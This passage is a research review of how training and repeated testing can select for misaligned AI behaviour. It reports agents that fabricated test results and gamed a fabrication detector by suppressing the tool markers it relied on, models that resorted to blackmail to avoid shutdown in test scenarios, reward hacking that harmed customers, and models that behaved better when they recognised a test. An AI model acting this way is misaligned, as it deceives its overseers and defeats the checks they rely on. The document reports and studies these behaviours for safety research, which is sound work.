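Developers can use tests that play no part in training to remove motives that the reward favours. For example, if Mallen's offer of a high reward for doing harm exposes a reward-seeker, developers can reject that model or change the training. Reward-seeking is then no longer the most successful motive. Developers might also use measurements of the model's internal activity or their own impressions from working with it.

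The same tests are less effective against a schemer, a model that tries to pass so that it will be released. If it passes, testing removes competing models that show their unwanted behaviour more openly and leaves the schemer in place.

Using the test repeatedly makes this problem worse, even if the test stays equally accurate. Suppose a fifth of candidates are good and always pass, while the rest are bad and pass a tenth of the time. A developer who tests one candidate and gives up if it fails has an 8% chance of releasing a bad model. A developer who keeps training new candidates until one passes has a 29% chance. If only 1% of candidates are good, the second developer's chance rises to 91%.

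The test may also become less accurate. Developers who see a bad result change the training, and may end up using tasks that closely resemble the test. Mallen warns that this can teach a model to behave well in tests or to recognise them, and thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ofria's self-copying programs had no motives, yet repeated testing favoured those that behaved differently under test conditions.

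#### A simulation of repeated testing

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this process over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for how good it looks on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

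The key quantity is the correlation, ρ, between looking good and being good. If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With no correlation, 25% of all beliefs are harmful but look good on the test. At a correlation of 0.8, which would be impressive for a real test, the figure is still about 10%. Since half of all beliefs look good on the test, about a fifth of those are harmful. Eicher found that even at 0.8, the deceptive beliefs that spread through the whole population varied from run to run. Much of this variation is drift, because without mutation a population can only lose beliefs, and chance helps determine which ones remain.

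In the simplest version, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% when the correlation was zero to 0% when it was perfect. The average test score was about 0.4 throughout, so it did not indicate how much deception remained.

In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the beliefs, 32% of those in the final population were deceptive. This comparison probably exaggerates the increase, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good while doing slight harm. Adding mutation helped models score much higher under strong selection, but their true value did not rise with their scores.

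Eicher then tried several remedies:

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators get better at telling good from bad | −0.10 | +0.05 (borderline) | −4 points |
| Questions change to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.06 | No reliable fall reported |
| Both of these, with mutation | No clear change | +0.12 | −9 points |

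Better evaluators therefore reduced deception on their own, but they also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining all three changes gave better results on every measure. One explanation is that mutation supplied new beliefs for the improved tests to select. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, however, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

The simulation used no language models, and real models do not hold fixed lists of independent beliefs. It is most useful as a warning that a test can agree well with what people want and still let harmful traits spread when developers use it generation after generation.

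#### Selection by users

Eicher's comparison with the real world also includes users. A model that scores well attracts more use, which gives it more influence on its successors through data, architecture or further fine-tuning. The simulation assumes this link and does not test it.

Where the link exists, users would select for whatever keeps them coming back. Competence is part of that, but sycophancy may be too, since the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. A developer can counteract such a preference, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update. But when users choose among models from many companies, no central developer can reverse their choices.

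### Agents that rewrite their own code

In some recent systems, an AI agent makes the changes and a program selects the results. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named partly after a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

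The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets the model use tools. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model's weights never change, so agents inherit only changes to the code around it.

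After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on one standard benchmark, up from 20%, and its improvements also worked with other language models. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. The archive preserves such variation, which simple selection would lose. A system that kept only the newest working agent did less well, because one bad change held back everything after it.

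The agents also learned to game a score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside them, sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these fabrications. To detect them, they had the code print special markers whenever the agent used a tool, and counted a fabrication whenever the model wrote the markers itself. An agent can avoid detection if its code stops printing the markers, because the model then has none to copy.

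Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which, over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 and another reached a perfect 2. In one case, an agent improved the score without solving the problem, which they call objective hacking. This happened less often when the agents could not see the code that checked for fabrication, but selection can still favour a loophole that an agent finds by chance. The researchers ran everything in isolated environments and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

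The original system could not change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, lets agents edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could favour agents that are good at producing better agents, but the search still depends on what the benchmark measures.

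### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also change without anyone choosing between versions of it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that update their weights, memory, tools or working procedures as they run. It calls harmful changes that arise in the process *misevolution*.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a programming benchmark three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code:

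| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The model's weights were the same in both cases. The strategies came from ordinary programming, where refusing is never useful, so an agent that relies on them may be less likely to refuse. Part of the effect may come from having more coding material in the prompt.

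Memory can also lead to reward hacking after training. In one study, researchers gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even when it harmed the customer or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, and a medical agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records, so the rate does not measure how often real experience would mislead an agent.

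Problems can also pass through tools, because a flaw in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it. Agents that wrote tools and reused them on later tasks introduced possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones about 93% of the time.

Safety declined gradually in agents that did update their weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues followed two Qwen models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. They tested the models' safety every ten steps, and the models gave fewer and fewer safe responses over 200 training steps. The training rewarded success at coding but not refusing harmful requests.

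## What this implies for training language models

Developers who want to prevent unintended behaviour can correct the measure that training rewards, change the model that training starts from, or change what the training examples imply about the model's character. They can also search for side effects before release. Researchers have tested each of these approaches on language models, and none works reliably by itself.

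### Repairing the measure

Closing the loopholes in a reward is the most direct remedy, because cheating that doesn't work gets no reward. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this remedy in *Shallow Beliefs*, as part of a larger experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately faulty tests, which a correct program would fail. The model could cheat in two ways, both described in the prompt. It could end the program before the tests ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs.

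Models that learned to cheat did so in almost every answer by the end of training, and they became more misaligned on unrelated tests. Models trained with the loopholes closed scored lower on misalignment. However, the researchers knew exactly which loopholes to close because they had chosen them, while developers usually have to find them first. Closing one loophole may also just make another the most rewarding one.

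Faulty tests are easier to find. Under GRPO, an unsolvable problem does no harm as long as every answer fails. But if one answer in a group of 16 succeeds by cheating, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, more than twice what each right answer gets when four of the 16 succeed. Running a known correct solution through the tests would expose many such problems before training starts. Later repairs may come too late, as OpenAI's repairs to the goblin reward did for GPT-5.5.

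### Limiting how hard training optimises

Developers who can't find every flaw can limit how far training moves the model by adding a KL penalty or stopping early. Either method also limits the improvements they want.

Golechha and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty in their replication of Anthropic's work on reward hacking. The larger Olmo model learned to cheat faster with a weaker penalty, but a stronger one often only delayed the cheating. The penalty may also have made the cheating harder to notice. In runs that differed only in the penalty, the models cheated at similar rates, but the model trained with the penalty more often worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated in its answer. This could happen because the penalty applies to every token, so changing a short piece of code adds less penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. The researchers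 compared too few runs to establish the effect or its cause.

Stopping early helps only if developers stop before the unwanted behaviour takes over. In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, a whole training run lasted 24 steps. Once the model cheats successfully in every answer to a problem, the updates almost stop, so ending the run after that changes little.

### Documents about the desired character

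Developers can also try to change what later training brings out by first training the model on documents that link two behaviours. Researchers call this stage midtraining, because it comes between pretraining and the later stages. Hahm and colleagues showed that such documents can make training on one behaviour produce the other. Jose and Stastny describe a related experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), in which documents linked certain tastes in cheese to pro-American values, and later training on one trait could bring out the other. A developer might use the same method to link ordinary helpfulness to honesty.

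Anthropic uses documents of this kind. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the character it wants its models to have and warns that their behaviour may not always match it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They tested the models in a scenario where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not written to address blackmail.

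Models learned the facts less well when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on answers may teach them that the assistant makes up information about itself. Models can also learn about a character without fully adopting it. Even when trained on documents, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

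#### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. The company made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well in difficult situations, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

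On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in earlier work. The effect was weaker in less similar tests. In most of the chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

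Surprisingly, stories about badly behaved AIs did no harm in the chat tests and sometimes helped. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI safety may make the subject more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than the lesson they taught.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general, while Anthropic's described the character that the model was supposed to become. The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks themselves rewarded harmless behaviour, which is a much easier test than training that rewards only correct answers. Nobody has yet swapped the documents while keeping the later training the same, which would help to show which difference matters. Jose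 and Stastny also cite Khursheed and colleagues (2026), who found no improvement from adding documents to other training on a constitution.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They don't change the reward or the starting model. On the persona account, this works because an honest character would also cheat if asked to, so cheating no longer strengthens a dishonest character.

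Jose and Stastny used two such prompts. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers find weaknesses in their environments. Models trained with these prompts still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

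The method has drawbacks. Asking for cheating makes it appear sooner, so a model may learn to cheat in an environment where it would otherwise have learned the task. According to Jose and Stastny, earlier work found that complex traits need specific prompts, and some beliefs are too complicated to fit in a prompt. Most importantly, developers can't add a prompt when someone else fine-tunes their model or when they don't know that an environment has a loophole.

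#### The same message in documents

Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model in advance. They used about 56,000 generated documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. One was an imaginary magazine article from 2035 about how the AI industry had learned to welcome reward hacking. They mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, trained Llama on the mixture and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Each condition without the documents had five runs, and each condition with them had four.

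Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original Llama did, defended it more often in a debate with another model, and was more approving of examples of its own cheating. A developer who asked the model about its beliefs would have concluded that the inoculation had succeeded.

Yet these models became more misaligned after learning to cheat than models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Each run's score averaged ten measures, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from tests of whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. The runs with documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and those without them from 0.25 to 0.36. The runs with documents also had a higher average on every measure. If the documents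 made no difference, all four runs with documents would outscore the five without them only about once in 126 times.

Some of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail test from about zero to about 90%. The researchers aren't sure why, and note that critics consider this kind of test unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a fairer picture of what learning to cheat added:

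| Model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after learning to cheat | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

With the loopholes closed, reinforcement learning raised the second model's score only to 0.334, so most of its rise with the loopholes open depended on the cheating. The original Llama's score rose only slightly, so an inoculation prompt had little misalignment to prevent on these nine measures.

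#### Why the documents may have failed

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. This is plausible because a text that argues against the association still has to mention both. The imaginary magazine article begins with a famous case of an AI exploiting a loophole and describes it as a warning.

The message may also not have matched what happened in training. The article praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them, but in training the model used the loopholes without reporting them, which is still bad behaviour by the article's standard. However, the model did become more approving of its own cheating answers, which is evidence against this explanation. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better.

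A control experiment tested whether documents could affect later generalisation at all. About 19,000 documents stated that AIs which exploit loopholes tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

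Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than remove one from pretraining. The distinction is not clean, since the inoculation documents were also meant to create a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. The experiment used one model and one environment, and trained only a small addition to the model's weights. More documents or full training might produce a different result.

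The experiment shows that a model can express a belief consistently without generalising from it as expected. This is a reason to be cautious about other work that uses documents to change models' beliefs, including the test that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about the grader. In that test, however, the models' actions also changed.

#### Whether the prompt works elsewhere

The evidence for inoculation prompts is better than for the documents, but it is mixed. Anthropic found in 2025 that such a prompt prevented reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment in its own models. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. They trained the smaller Olmo model six times with different instructions, ranging from requests to cheat to warnings that cheating was misaligned. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. On two of the tests, misalignment rates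 were highest under the inoculation prompts.

This is a weak negative result, because there was only one run for each prompt. The runs also used a KL penalty, and later experiments suggested that misalignment is more common without one, so there may have been little misalignment for the prompts to prevent. Jose and Stastny did more runs and found a clear effect, but they also used only one model. Developers who use the method would need to check that it works on their own models.

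Inoculation can also fail after other training. When Jose and Stastny combined the prompts with their documents, the prompts still reduced misalignment overall, but the prompt about passing the grading script worked unreliably, even though the documents were meant to reinforce its message.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Adding examples of good behaviour may teach a model to behave well only in situations like those examples. Anthropic had this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but the dilemmas required it to act through software tools.

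Kutasov and colleagues think that the model fell back on its prior from pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

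| Training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI gives people advice about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of examples shows that imitation has a limited effect. Training on them reduced the rate of unintended behaviour by only about a third, even though every example resembled the tests and had the right outcome. Training on examples of advice to people worked far better with a tenth of the data, although none of those examples put the model itself in a tempting situation.

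Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison between the second and third rows supports this, because the AI refuses to misbehave in both. But a model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

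Training on examples that resemble a test also makes the test less useful. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This fits Mallen's suspicion about Sonnet 4.5.

More varied training also helped. The researchers added descriptions of software tools to conversations about harmful requests, although the model did not need them. This produced a small but significant improvement in the dilemmas where the model did have to use tools, presumably because the descriptions made the training conversations more like the settings where safety training had previously failed to apply.

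These methods do not replace a sound reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in an environment that encourages it.

#### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a statement of research priorities that summarises a team's experience, not an experiment that others can check. It is still significant because Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its models since Opus 4.5.

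Both accounts can be true. Training on advice carried over to three fictional dilemmas and to a broader automated assessment, but a model in use encounters far more situations. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests may have missed harmful behaviour.

More recent work suggests fixes for known problems can generalise quite well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

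The agents chose their methods by repeatedly testing them on safety benchmarks, so these methods were also selected on a measure. The checks on tests not used in that selection make it less likely that the methods merely exploited the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues studied failures that people had already identified and could measure, so their results are less informative about behaviours that nobody has thought to test.

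### Automated searches for side effects

Each remedy can have its own side effects, and a fixed list of tests will miss any that nobody predicted. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for such effects by comparing a model before and after a change.

The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and has both versions answer the same prompts. A language model then reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes a possible difference between the versions in plain words, such as that the new version gives more warnings. Another language model tests this description on answers to new prompts from the same group. It scores one answer at a time on how well it fits the description of each version, without being told which version wrote it. The method keeps a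 description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. Because it tests many descriptions, it adjusts the statistics so that only about 5% of those it keeps should be false.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a Google model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instructions. They ran the search four times for each persona, and it identified the persona every time, even though they counted only prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the groups of these prompts revealed the persona.

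Instructions to adopt a persona tend to affect many answers, so they should be easy to detect. Training can have subtler effects. For one set of prompts, the search confirmed 108 of 135 proposed differences between a Llama model and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. It confirmed only 41 when a model's stored knowledge had been edited. The differences confirmed after the edit were also weaker. Given one answer from each version, the scores ordered them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 74% for the reasoning model and 50% for guessing.

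Rare behaviours are even harder to detect. If a habit appears in 1% of the new version's answers, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it. Even if the search proposed the right description, and the two versions were otherwise identical, the scores would order a pair correctly only 50.5% of the time. The search is therefore best at finding broad changes in style or attitude. It could easily miss goblins in a few answers per thousand, or harmful behaviour that needs an unusual trigger.

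The search also misses any difference that does not appear in answers to its prompts. The persona account can help identify which rare traits those prompts should try to bring out.

### Testing during training

Developers can run these checks on checkpoints as well as on the finished model. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with the Claude 4 models, and noticed several problems this way, including the blackmail. Finding a fault early gives developers a chance to fix the data or the reward before the next stage of training builds on it. Comparing checkpoints also narrows the search for a cause, because a behaviour that appears between two checkpoints probably depends on something that happened between them.

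The tests have to be frequent enough to catch rapid changes. Nearly all of Jose and Stastny's document-trained models began cheating within 10 to 15 steps, so a test every 20 steps would have found the behaviour only after it was established. A single good result can also be misleading. In some long runs by Golechha and colleagues, a model learned to cheat, lost almost all its reward, and then learned to cheat again more reliably. A developer who tested it during the collapse might have thought the problem had gone away.

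Frequent testing uses computing time, which is a reason to run a few tests that need little computation often and broader searches less often. Frequent testing also creates more opportunities to select for models that merely pass the tests. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of all training decisions until the end, much as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Golechha and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat, adding different instructions to the tests. Telling the model that it was taking a test reduced misaligned answers more than telling it to behave well. The experiment was small, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the test in several cases, and its answers in all of those cases were harmless.

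Written reasoning may become less useful for spotting unintended behaviours. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activations directly, during training and after release.
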